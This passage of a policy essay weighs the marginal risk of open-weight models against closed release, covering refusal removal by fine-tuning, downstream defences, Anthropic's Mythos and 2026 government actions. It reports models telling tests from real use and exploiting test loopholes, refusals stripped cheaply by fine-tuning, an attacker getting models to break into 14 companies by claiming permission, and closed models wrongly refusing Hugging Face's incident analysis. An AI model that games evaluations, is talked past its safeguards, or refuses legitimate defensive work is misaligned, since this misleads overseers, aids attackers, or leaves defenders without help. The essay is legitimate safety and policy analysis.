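OpenAI was also testing a model that it wanted to release. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that a developer has little reason to look hard for dangers it can't remove. OpenAI did look and published what it found, although the findings supported a release. According to Casper and colleagues, gpt-oss was still the only leading open-weight model with a published test of this kind in March 2026, so it is hard to say what other developers would have found or disclosed. Outside testers would remove the conflict of interest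 but could still miss dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, which can hide those abilities.

The capability these tests measure is much more a property of the model than safety is. If no realistic amount of training enables a model to find errors in a laboratory procedure, it will fail at that task for both a terrorist and a vaccine researcher, and a tester can discover this without knowing who will use it. The result still depends on the attacker's budget and tools. Much of the improvement in biology, for instance, came from the browser. But a tester can specify the budget and tools in advance, unlike a stranger's intentions.

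Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since a worst-case fine-tuning test is one form of the red teaming they recommend. If W is too low for a particular harm under every realistic attacker, the test can even show that the model is safe with respect to that harm, no matter who has the model.

A high W does not show the opposite, because the test does not measure whether a terrorist could find a laboratory or a supplier willing to fill his order. The test also helps little with phishing, because any model that can write an ordinary email can already do what a fraudster needs.

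## Marginal risk and the case for open weights

A worst-case fine-tuning test measures what an altered model can do, but the harm from releasing it also depends on what people could already do without it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that if defences have to be outside models anyway, "there might not be a big difference" in safety between open and closed release. They wanted researchers to use evidence to compare the two for each type of misuse, and did not say that open release is always acceptable.

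Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI safety is not a model property supports open release only if someone can also show that providers would stop little of a particular harm, or that the model would add little to it. Provider-level safeguards are also outside the model, and a developer who publishes the weights gives them up for every private copy. If a model can't judge what its users intend, a provider who can watch an account over time becomes more useful, which is a reason to keep the model closed. Narayanan and Kapoor listed monitoring as a possible advantage of closed models.

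### Six steps and two cases

Kapoor and colleagues designed a framework for making this comparison, which they adapted from the way computer security experts analyse threats. An analyst takes one type of misuse at a time and works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open models.
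3. List the defences that already exist, both technical and legal.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the added harm, with new defences as well as old ones.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

The third step can raise an estimate as well as lower it. AI-generated child sexual abuse material, for example, may overwhelm police forces that could cope with the earlier volume.

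Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though the researchers noted that the gaps did not make the studies wrong. The same gaps also keep the studies from showing that the risk was low.

The group then worked through two cases, as the evidence stood in early 2024.

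| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Altering images of people to make them sexual, without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Lone hackers, small groups and states | Individuals and online groups, targeting people they know and public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers have long had automated tools and need only one flaw | Photo editing and face-swapping; one bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
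| Existing defences | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders searching first | Platforms remove known images, but the software is everywhere |
| Evidence that open models add harm | No known case of successful malicious use | Vast numbers of images, models fine-tuned on particular people, documented victims |
| Ease of defence | AI also helps defenders, who know their own systems better | Hard, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
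| Main assumption | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and use them | People will go on misusing models already released |
| Marginal risk | Low | Considerable |

The framework does not automatically favour open release, as the case of intimate images shows. A closed provider can refuse to make any such images, while anyone can get round the same refusal in an open model. A closed provider can do much less to prevent hackers from searching for software flaws, because it would have to tell a hacker from a programmer checking her own code. Kapoor and colleagues made this point themselves, and it applies the context argument to providers.

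They also said that the framework can't settle whether to release a model. It has no way to weigh the benefits of release against the added risk, and it covers only harms that somebody has already thought of. It also leaves out scenarios in which an AI system itself takes power, which they called speculative.

### How fragility affects the comparison

The comparison between open and closed release can be put in a simple form. For one type of misuse, let U be the harm that a model with no safeguards would add to what attackers can already do. Let *s* be the share of that harm that a closed provider would prevent, through refusals, filters, monitoring and bans together. If attackers can easily remove an open model's refusals, open release adds U and closed release adds (1 − *s*)U. The difference between them is

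U − (1 − *s*)U = *s*U

Open and closed release are about equally safe if attackers have good alternatives, which makes U small, or if the provider stops little misuse, which makes *s* small. Both are probably true of phishing. For the altered images, U and *s* are both large.

The ten-example experiments affect both sides of this comparison. When a provider sells fine-tuning, customers can train away the model's refusals, which lowers *s* and makes the closed model more like an open one. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) uses this result to argue that restricting open weights addresses only one route to an unguarded model. Gomes adds that European rules impose duties on people who significantly modify a model, but that removing its refusals takes too little compute to count as a significant modification.

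The same experiments mean that a developer releasing open weights can't subtract anything from U for refusal training. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, has accepted this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Z.AI and Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety. They say that safety training is the only mitigation that still applies after release, so the remaining risk depends largely on whether it survives further training. They recommend assessing an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, and setting a lower cap on dangerous abilities than for a closed model.

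Gomes's argument was stronger in 2023, when OpenAI's screening missed all the harmful examples that Qi's team uploaded. A provider can improve its screening or stop offering fine-tuning for its best models. Suppose U is 100 and a provider with a badly guarded fine-tuning service prevents 10% of the harm. Open release is then worse by 10. If the provider closes the service and adds filters that prevent 80%, open release is worse by 80, although the open model has not changed. Better provider safeguards therefore raise the marginal risk of open weights relative to closed release.

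These percentages are invented, and the fine-tuning experiments measured neither U nor *s*. U also depends on what other models are available. An attacker can break a capable but poorly guarded closed model for under $300, as FAR.AI estimated for two of the four it compared. As long as this is possible, an open model of similar ability adds less risk than it would if every provider were careful.

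### The cyber verdict after 2026

The low estimate for software flaws depended on a lack of evidence and an assumption about defenders, both of which had weakened by the end of 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had successfully automated the search for flaws with an open model. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries. This report is evidence that criminals find open models useful. It does not show that the model found any new flaws or that the hackers would have failed with other tools, so the size of the marginal risk remains uncertain.

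The assumption was that defenders would have better tools than attackers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July the UK AI Security Institute put the gap in cyber ability at four to seven months. A defender who gets the best closed model as soon as it exists therefore has a few months to find and fix flaws before an attacker can download an equally good one.

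That head start exists only because some developers keep their best models closed. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release and gave to selected organisations for defensive work. If a developer published the weights of the world's best hacking model on the day it finished training, attackers and defenders would get it at the same time. The low marginal risk of today's open models in cybersecurity depends partly on the most capable models staying closed, so using it to argue for opening those too would be a mistake.

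Several Chinese developers have become more cautious after signals from their government about the risks. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest Qwen model. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that models' cyber ability "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm", which suggests he thinks the most serious risks are still to come. Once a model's weights are public, though, an attacker could try to train the lost skills back in.

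The 2024 verdict on marginal risk still looks right for open models that can do no more than their predecessors. It is out of date for the strongest open models, but the evidence doesn't yet support confidently calling their marginal risk high.

### A baseline that moves

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, and critics object that this baseline rises with every release. Suppose five open models come out one after another, and each raises the risk of some harm by 10% over the level after the previous release.

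| Release | Risk (start = 100) | Rise over the previous level | Rise over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110.0 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121.0 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 133.1 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 146.4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 161.1 | 10% | 61% |

Suppose five successive releases each raise the risk by 10%. A rule that allowed any release adding less than 15% would permit all five, although together they raise the risk by 61% (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61). A fixed limit of 30% above the starting level would block the third, which would bring the total increase to 33%.

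The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and says companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before they measure marginal risk against it. The problem is worse for open models. As *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, a provider can quickly withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but an open one remains available and becomes part of the baseline for the next release. The same paper describes judging each open release against the last as a slippery slope.

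*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that developers do not consistently specify whether they measure marginal risk against a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, or a "post-AI" baseline, which includes the riskiest models already available. Narayanan and Kapoor's March 2024 essay describes marginal risk as the risk added to that from "existing models (and non-AI technologies)". This is a post-AI baseline, so it is open to the objection.

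Competition makes this worse. With a lag of four months, a developer might argue that releasing a model only brings the harm forward a little, because a rival will soon publish one as good anyway. Every rival can make the same argument, so they may all release models that none would have released alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) generally favours using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but it warns that counting competitors' expected models could make each company reckless because it expects the others to be. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, the research organisation GovAI adds that standards could fall suddenly if one company lowers its safeguards and many others follow.

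Percentages can also mislead because they leave out the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is many more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks, so analysts should report the added harm in absolute terms.

Kapoor and colleagues (2024) partly answer this by saying that analysts can measure marginal risk against "other (possibly hypothetical) baselines" as well as the present situation. Someone could therefore compare all five releases with the world before the first and see the 61%. But the paper doesn't require this comparison, and a developer who wants to publish a model has an incentive to choose the most recent baseline. In May 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that panic about open release was unwarranted, but advised people to "continue to regularly re-evaluate the risks". Repeating the assessment helps only if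 some of the comparisons use a fixed baseline.

A better reply is that defences improve too. If society cut the remaining risk by 5% after each release, the five releases would raise risk by about 25% instead of 61%. If it cut the remaining risk by 10% each time, risk would end up about 5% below where it started. The *International AI Safety Report* also accepts that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between email, where companies update filters all the time, and biology.

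The objection is sound against release decisions that look only at the previous model. Marginal risk is still useful, because blocking a model that adds no risk would not make anyone safer. A regulator needs the marginal figure to know what a restriction would achieve, and a fixed ceiling to know when to impose one. Nobody can measure the risk of a cyberattack or an epidemic to within 10%, so even a regulator with a fixed ceiling might not notice the increases until several had accumulated.

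### What open release gives up and what it offers

A developer can't take back a model's weights once they are published, which favours waiting when a period of closed use would reveal something important. Suppose open release brings extra benefits worth 10 a month, and there is a 5% chance that the model will enable harm worth 1,000. If three months of closed use would expose the danger, waiting forgoes benefits of 30 and prevents an expected loss of 50. If it would take six months, waiting forgoes 60, so the developer should publish at once. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners tested it first, then more people could use it as a service, and the weights came last. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights.

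The other main drawback of open weights is that developers can't monitor how people use them. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found accounts using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, then banned and reported them. If these users had run an open model on their own machines, its developer couldn't have seen what they were doing. The case shows that providers catch some serious misuse, but it doesn't show how much they miss.

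Defenders sometimes need a model that will not refuse them. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company tried to use advanced closed models to investigate. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable blocked its attempts to analyse the attack, apparently because they misclassified the analysis as an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Here the context argument counts against closed providers, because an investigator and an attacker may submit the same code. A provider could solve the problem for well-known companies by giving them special access, but a small hospital with a compromised server would have more trouble proving its identity during an emergency.

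The privacy that open weights offer is harder to replace. Kapoor and colleagues mention healthcare and finance, where an organisation may be unable to send its records to a developer but can run an open model on its own computers. Nobody else sees what a private copy is doing, whether a hospital or a fraudster is running it, so no rule about release can preserve the hospital's privacy without also preserving the fraudster's.

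Developers can't recall open weights once they are released, which benefits users who depend on a particular model. A closed developer can withdraw a model that a hospital has built its software on, or retire one that scientists need to repeat an experiment. Much of the safety research on fine-tuning would also have been impossible without public weights.

The argument about power is that a few companies should not decide what everyone's AI may do. Kapoor and colleagues say that developers of closed models decide this alone, while people who adapt an open model can choose differently. Gomes is concerned with countries that can't train their own models. He cites research that found public cloud regions (clusters of data centres that rent out computing) in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors AI needs. For many other countries, downloading a smaller open model is the only way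 to run one within their borders.

Open weights spread control over the use of models more than control over their creation. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would cost about $6 million, and they did not expect open release to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. The *International AI Safety Report* says that open release probably increases competition among companies that build applications, but that its effect on competition among companies that train models is uncertain. Users can keep a model that has been released, but they still depend on the developer for the next one, as Alibaba showed when it withheld its newest weights.

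Most of these benefits come from open models in general, including ones well below the leading edge. A bank that sorts documents, for example, does not need a model with the most advanced hacking ability. The added risk comes mostly from the few models that can do something harmful that existing ones can't. Tse and colleagues therefore propose the strictest tests and outside audits for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes tiers of openness that depend on a risk assessment. The case for open weights is strong for most models. It is much weaker for a model that would be the first to give attackers a serious new ability in hacking or biology, and the argument that safety is not a model property does not make it stronger.

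### What governments did with the argument

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the US Department of Commerce to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published the report in July 2024. Using marginal risk as its standard, the agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, but also too little to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act. This is close to the position of Kapoor and colleagues, but adds ongoing government monitoring.

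The debate in 2026 was more commercial. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. CBS News counted more than 70 companies backing it, and by 27 August the published copy listed about 270 organisations. These included Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI but not Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly disagreed with parts of the letter.

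The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. Its case is mostly about competition, cost and customers' control of their own data. On safety, it argues that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers and that closed systems can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect. It asks for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which sounds like the fourth step of the framework. But if a regulator waits until an open model has caused harm, it will be too late to withdraw the model. Many signatories sell chips, hosting or products that depend on open models, just as Anthropic earns its money from a closed one.

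Days later the White House took a similar position. President Trump had signed an order in June that let the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August officials showed companies a plan for voluntary testing that left out open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption covered open-weight models made by US companies and that the government did not intend to publish the plan. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that only closed US models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go to the government for testing, but that open models might face review later if their abilities increased sharply.

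Exempting models that trail the leaders by several months is defensible on grounds of marginal risk, but exempting models because they are open is not. After a bad test result, a developer can repair or withdraw a closed model but can only delay the release of an open one. A later review would be of little use unless it took place before the release of the more capable model.

American concern about open weights has since centred on who makes them. In November, Republicans on two House committees published a report on Chinese open models, which Uren (2026) discusses in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*. In August, 60% of American use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Closed US models could cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text. The report recommends building up American alternatives, along with chip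 controls and action against companies that train their models on the outputs of US ones. Uren finds its account of the security risks vague. In the latest official US statement, on 24 November, a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy "has been strong support for" open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*.

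China supplies many of the leading open models and has moved towards controlling some of them. On 16 October its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists the thresholds for large models as 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's top ten. Narayanan and Kapoor had called the first threshold arbitrary when Western policymakers chose it. The controls would not apply to access to many models through websites and apps, so the draft treats handing over the weights as more serious than running a service.

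The draft does not ban open release. A ministry spokesperson said that technology already in the public domain would be exempt, and that exports for open-source development could get automatic licences, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Safety may not be the only motive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the same export list has recently included technologies that give China leverage over other countries, such as rare-earth processing. Consultation on the draft closed on 15 November, but a temporary rule took effect on the day of the announcement. It requires Chinese companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, which gives officials a record of what is leaving the country before they decide what to license.

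## How well downstream defences work, and who pays for them

Even if refusal training can't stop misuse, that doesn't show that other defences can. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for putting defences where attacks arrive, but the evidence that this works is much stronger for some harms than for others.

### Email, DNA orders and software flaws

A mail system compares links with a list of malicious addresses. It also checks whether the sending server has permission to use the address shown, whether that sender has a history of fraud and whether the wording resembles known scams. Mail companies and employers run these checks, and web browsers run another if someone follows a link. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds operating system security features and staff training to these defences.

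Of these checks, the one on wording depends most on who or what wrote the message, because a language model can write each recipient a different message in faultless prose. The number of messages matters too. If a fraudster sends n messages, the filter misses a share m of them and a share c of the people who see one are deceived, the number of victims is

V = n × m × c

Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages, a filter misses 1% of them, and 2% of the people who receive those fall for them, which makes 200 victims. If AI lets him send ten times as many messages and makes each twice as persuasive, the same filter leaves 4,000 victims. To bring the number back to 200, the filter would have to miss only 0.05% of messages. These figures are invented, but they show why a filter may protect people less well even if it judges each message as accurately as before.

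Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *AI safety is not a model property* that email scanners and lists of malicious addresses "have gradually gotten pretty good". They don't give a miss rate for fraud written by either people or models. Their confidence comes from these defences' long record against human attackers. That record is reasonable evidence for the checks on senders and links, but weaker evidence for the check on wording.

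Proponents of downstream defences most often favour DNA screening for biology. Someone who wants to build a virus without a sample of it would normally order pieces of its DNA from a company. The company can compare the order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and find out who the customer is. Screening can work wherever the customer got the idea, but its success depends on how he designed the sequence. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) points out that AI might help people develop variants of known toxins or pathogens that are harder to detect, possibly including some that get past the controls at commercial laboratories. AI could also improve the screening, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but the defence will need constant updating to keep up with new variants.

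Incomplete coverage is the other difficulty. If nine companies out of ten screen their orders, a customer who picks one at random has a 90% chance of being screened, but a terrorist who knows which company doesn't screen will go there. A single miss may also be enough to cause an epidemic, whereas a mail filter that misses one fraud in a thousand is doing very well. Narayanan and Kapoor again give no measured rate.

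Rescorla, an internet security specialist, also wants defences against biological and chemical weapons to be mainly in the physical world, but his reason is that nobody can stop terrorists from using open-weight models, which leaves few other options. He notes that nuclear material is very hard to get, while many of the starting materials for chemical and biological weapons are readily available. His argument is a reason for governments to spend money on physical defences, but it doesn't establish that those defences will work.

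To defend against a software flaw, someone has to find it, the program's maintainers have to write a fix, called a patch, and everyone who runs the program has to install it. Once they have, no attacker can use the flaw, whatever tools he has. But all of this has to happen before an attacker finds the same flaw. Part of that race became measurable in 2026.

### Resilience instead of restriction

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that governments should choose resilience over nonproliferation. Resilience is a society's capacity to deal with harm, including by acting beforehand to make it less likely or less severe. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can get powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open weights.

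In the misuse section, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI helps defenders too. A company can use a model to find flaws in its own systems and fix them before attackers exploit them. If developers train models to refuse such work, defenders can no longer use them for it, but determined attackers can still train their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want policymakers to look at the balance between attack and defence in each field, not just at what an attacker could do with a model.

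They also count some technical safeguards as nonproliferation, including removing dual-use abilities from a model and making it hard for others to fine-tune. This definition covers much of the research on tamper resistance. They believe that nonproliferation measures, with limited exceptions, make society less resilient in the long run. They worry that a society relying on a single barrier would have little else in place if someone leaked a model's weights or the safeguard failed.

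This is a good argument against relying on such safeguards alone, but a weaker one against having them, because a developer can filter its training data while a government pays for better DNA screening. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nonproliferation draws attention away from other defences. That may be true, but they don't offer evidence of how much attention it diverts.

On cybersecurity, "AI safety is not a model property" argued that automated tools for finding flaws tended to favour defenders, and that restricting them would be counterproductive "unless this offense-defense balance changes". A year later, there was reason to ask whether the balance had changed.

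### Mythos and the comparison with older tools

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from general release because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, Anthropic reported thousands of flaws across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mythos also turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks. About 50 organisations got access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their own software first.

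Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the journalist Derek Thompson on 21 May in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Thompson had accepted much of their view of AI and jobs but thought the risks of AI justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan compare models like Mythos with two kinds of older software. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and checks for crashes. A symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would send a program down each path in its code. Both have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, including attackers, but defenders knew their own systems better and could examine them more deeply. The tools became a standard part of defence, which also paid for much of their development. Kapoor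 and Narayanan ask why language models, which build on these tools, should need a more drastic response.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such changes can be painful. When worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a while, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They think government action might have reduced the damage. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies to be at real risk from AI, and they accept that restricting the most advanced models might help in the short run.

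Anthropic made the same comparison with fuzzers in its technical post on Mythos, and also expected defenders to have the advantage "eventually". So the company that withheld the model and two of the best-known critics of withholding models agree about the probable long-term outcome. They disagree about what to do until then, and the history of fuzzers is less helpful on that question.

A fuzzer also does less of the attack than Mythos. It reports that a program crashed, and then a skilled person usually has to work out whether the crash is useful and write the attack. Mythos could do this part as well. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a case which suggests that older models can already do some of it. A young man in Addis Ababa broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was careless, and edited his CV on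 the server he used for the attacks. His instructions were often vague, and Claude researched exposed services, looked for weaknesses and wrote the code.

The models raised few objections because the attacker said he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its rules and Opus flagged nine. Uren concludes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that nobody can tell legitimate security work from crime without knowing the context, and that governments should concentrate on making systems harder to break into. But the 14 companies had downstream defences, and the attacker got through them despite being unskilled.

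### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

When Anthropic announced Mythos, over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed. According to the company's 22 May update, as quoted in skybrian-links' *Project Glasswing* (2026), a link blog post, Mythos had by then found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Anthropic said that finding flaws had become much easier and that the bottleneck was now the people who had to check, report and patch them.

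According to *The Receipts Are In*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to open-source maintainers in roughly a month, and the maintainers had patched 75 of them (14%). Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

The average time to patch was two weeks, which sounds quick but includes only the flaws that maintainers had already fixed. In a programme about a month old, a repair that takes three months can't appear in the average at all. A fairer estimate also counts the time that the other 455 flaws had been waiting. If Anthropic sent its reports evenly over 30 days, those flaws had been waiting 15 days on average. The daily rate of repair, r, is the number of patches divided by the total number of days that all the flaws spent unpatched:

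r = 75 / (75 × 14 + 455 × 15) ≈ 0.0095

About 1% of the unpatched flaws were therefore patched each day. If that rate, r, stayed the same, the share still unpatched after t days would be e^(−rt), and half the flaws would be patched after about 73 days.

| Time since the report | Share of flaws still without a patch |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 75% |
| 90 days | 42% |
| 4 months | 32% |
| 7 months | 14% |

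This is a rough calculation from the first weeks of one programme. Maintainers may fix the easy flaws first, which would leave more unfixed later than the table suggests. They may also get faster if they receive help.

Independent experts could not check much of this. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complains that almost none of the flaws had a patch, that something about the data seemed "fishy" and that Anthropic would not release the details. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Many sceptics cite a study by the security company AISLE, which *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* summarises. AISLE found that cheaper open models could identify the same flaws as Mythos when given detailed context, such as which part of the code to examine and what sort of flaw to look for.

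Knowing where to look is a large part of the work, so the study doesn't show that the open models are equally good. But if the sceptics about Mythos are even partly right, defenders have less time to patch their software, because attackers can already download some of what Anthropic was holding back.

### Whether a few months is enough

Open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restrictions can gain only a few months, the urgent task is to use that time to strengthen defences. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much defenders can do in a few months.

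By the table's estimates, between a seventh and a third of the reported flaws would still have no patch when an equally capable open model arrived. At 530 reports a month, Anthropic would also need nearly a year to report all 6,202 flaws that Mythos rated as serious. Some will turn out to be harmless or less serious, but reporting even half would take about six months.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* explains that, by convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes its details 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner. The delay gives users time to update. But a patch can reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Anthropic reported that Mythos could turn flaws that were public but not yet widely patched into working attacks, so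 defenders who used to have weeks to install an update may now have days.

Governments have begun to act on this. In June the US cyber defence agency, CISA, cut the time federal officials have to deal with serious flaws in their networks to three days, citing AI, according to CNA's *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the Five Eyes cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand wrote in a joint warning on 22 June, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026).

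The agencies' advice was mostly familiar. Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* lists five steps: disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, control who can log in, and prepare for a breach. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that defences against attacks using AI will look much like existing ones. It also means the agencies were asking organisations to do within months what many had failed to do for years.

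A few months is probably enough for a large software company with early access to the best model. Mozilla reported that Mythos had found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Rescorla warns against generalising from this case, because Mozilla had the model before attackers did. He thinks that without that advantage, attackers will often find and use the same flaws before defenders can distribute patches. He judges that the current situation favours attackers and may do so for some time.

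A few months makes little difference to a hospital that relies on a machine its manufacturer no longer updates, because no patch will come. The hospital can disconnect or replace the machine, and both cost money. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that governments help such places by paying experts to test their systems with AI and by funding rewards for people who report flaws. Most public institutions could not buy and carry out that much work in four months.

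The long-term prospects are better. Some engineers argue that a program contains a finite number of flaws, so AI should eventually help find nearly all of them. Developers could also rewrite old programs in languages that rule out whole classes of mistakes. This used to be too expensive in most cases, but Rescorla reports that developers used Anthropic's Fable model to move Bun, a widely used programming tool, to the safer language Rust in less than two weeks. But people can't easily check so much new code, and he considers the security of such large rewrites an open question.

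So the condition that Narayanan and Kapoor attached to their claim in 2025 now at least partly applies. For now, the balance seems to have moved towards attackers wherever maintainers or users are short of staff. That strengthens the case for resilience, because the work is more urgent, and the case for delay, because every extra month lets maintainers fix more flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept the case for delay, saying that voluntary testing before release could help if it gives defenders time to prepare.

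Crude restrictions can harm the defenders they are meant to help. In June, according to CNA, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models, and the company had to disable a version of Mythos. Such an order denies the model to foreign hospitals and software maintainers as well as foreign spies.

### Who pays

The March 2024 essay admits that downstream defences "impose a great cost on the rest of society". It gives the example of realistic photographs, which no longer prove anything because AI could have made them, so everyone has to learn new ways of judging what they see.

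Rescorla's account of one remedy, C2PA, shows how widely that cost can spread. The standard attaches a signed record of origin to a picture or video. For it to work, camera makers have to put secret keys in their devices, and every editing program has to update the record when it changes a picture. Messaging apps and social networks often strip the record out, and no web browser displays it. A dedicated attacker could probably also extract a key from a camera and sign a fake. All these companies would have to spend money on a problem that AI developers helped to create, and they would still solve only part of it.

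Narayanan and Kapoor believe developers have a moral duty to bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones. But "legally speaking, we have no tool to enforce that". If safety were a property of models, a developer would be liable only when its model failed to behave as promised. When a fraudster uses a model to write an ordinary email, the model has not failed in that sense, and it is unclear how to divide responsibility among the developer, the host and everyone else involved.

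They would first give hosts a duty to monitor and report misuse. They also want AI companies to publish regular reports on how people misuse their models. In support, they cite the least-cost-avoider principle from the economic analysis of law, which assigns the duty to prevent a harm to whoever can do so most cheaply, if prevention costs less than the harm.

Suppose a phishing campaign would cost a company $100,000. The model's host could detect it for $2,000, the mail company could block it for $5,000, and the employer could train its staff to recognise it for $40,000. Under the principle, the duty falls to the host because its cost is lowest. If the fraudster runs an open-weight model on his own computer, there is no separate host, so the duty falls to the mail company. The principle therefore supports both parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal, which places duties on hosts and relies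 on downstream defences when there is no host.

The principle fits less well with their view that developers should pay because they profit. The maintainer of an open-source program can usually fix its flaws most cheaply, but may be a volunteer who earns nothing from AI. Making maintainers responsible would be efficient but plainly unfair. A government could avoid this by having someone else pay for the work, for instance by taxing AI companies and giving the money to maintainers. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suggest that such taxes could support journalism and the arts.

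By May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan were putting the matter differently. They listed as an advantage of resilience that it "does not impose costs on AI companies", and said that restrictions are tempting partly because it is morally satisfying to burden the companies that create the risk. They weren't withdrawing their earlier claim that developers owe something. But if the companies don't pay for resilience, the public has to, and they explain well why it has not done so. A president can restrict a company with one order, while resilience requires many agencies and organisations to act together and Congress to provide money, and decades of added procedures have given many people in the US government the power to block a decision.

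This is a serious practical weakness in their position, since it depends on a government doing what they say it does badly. They answer that the government needs to learn to do these things anyway, and that a barrier which lasts only a few months will make the damage worse if nobody has prepared for its end. The second point is persuasive for cybersecurity, where those months are already passing, but it leaves open how a hospital would pay for its defences.

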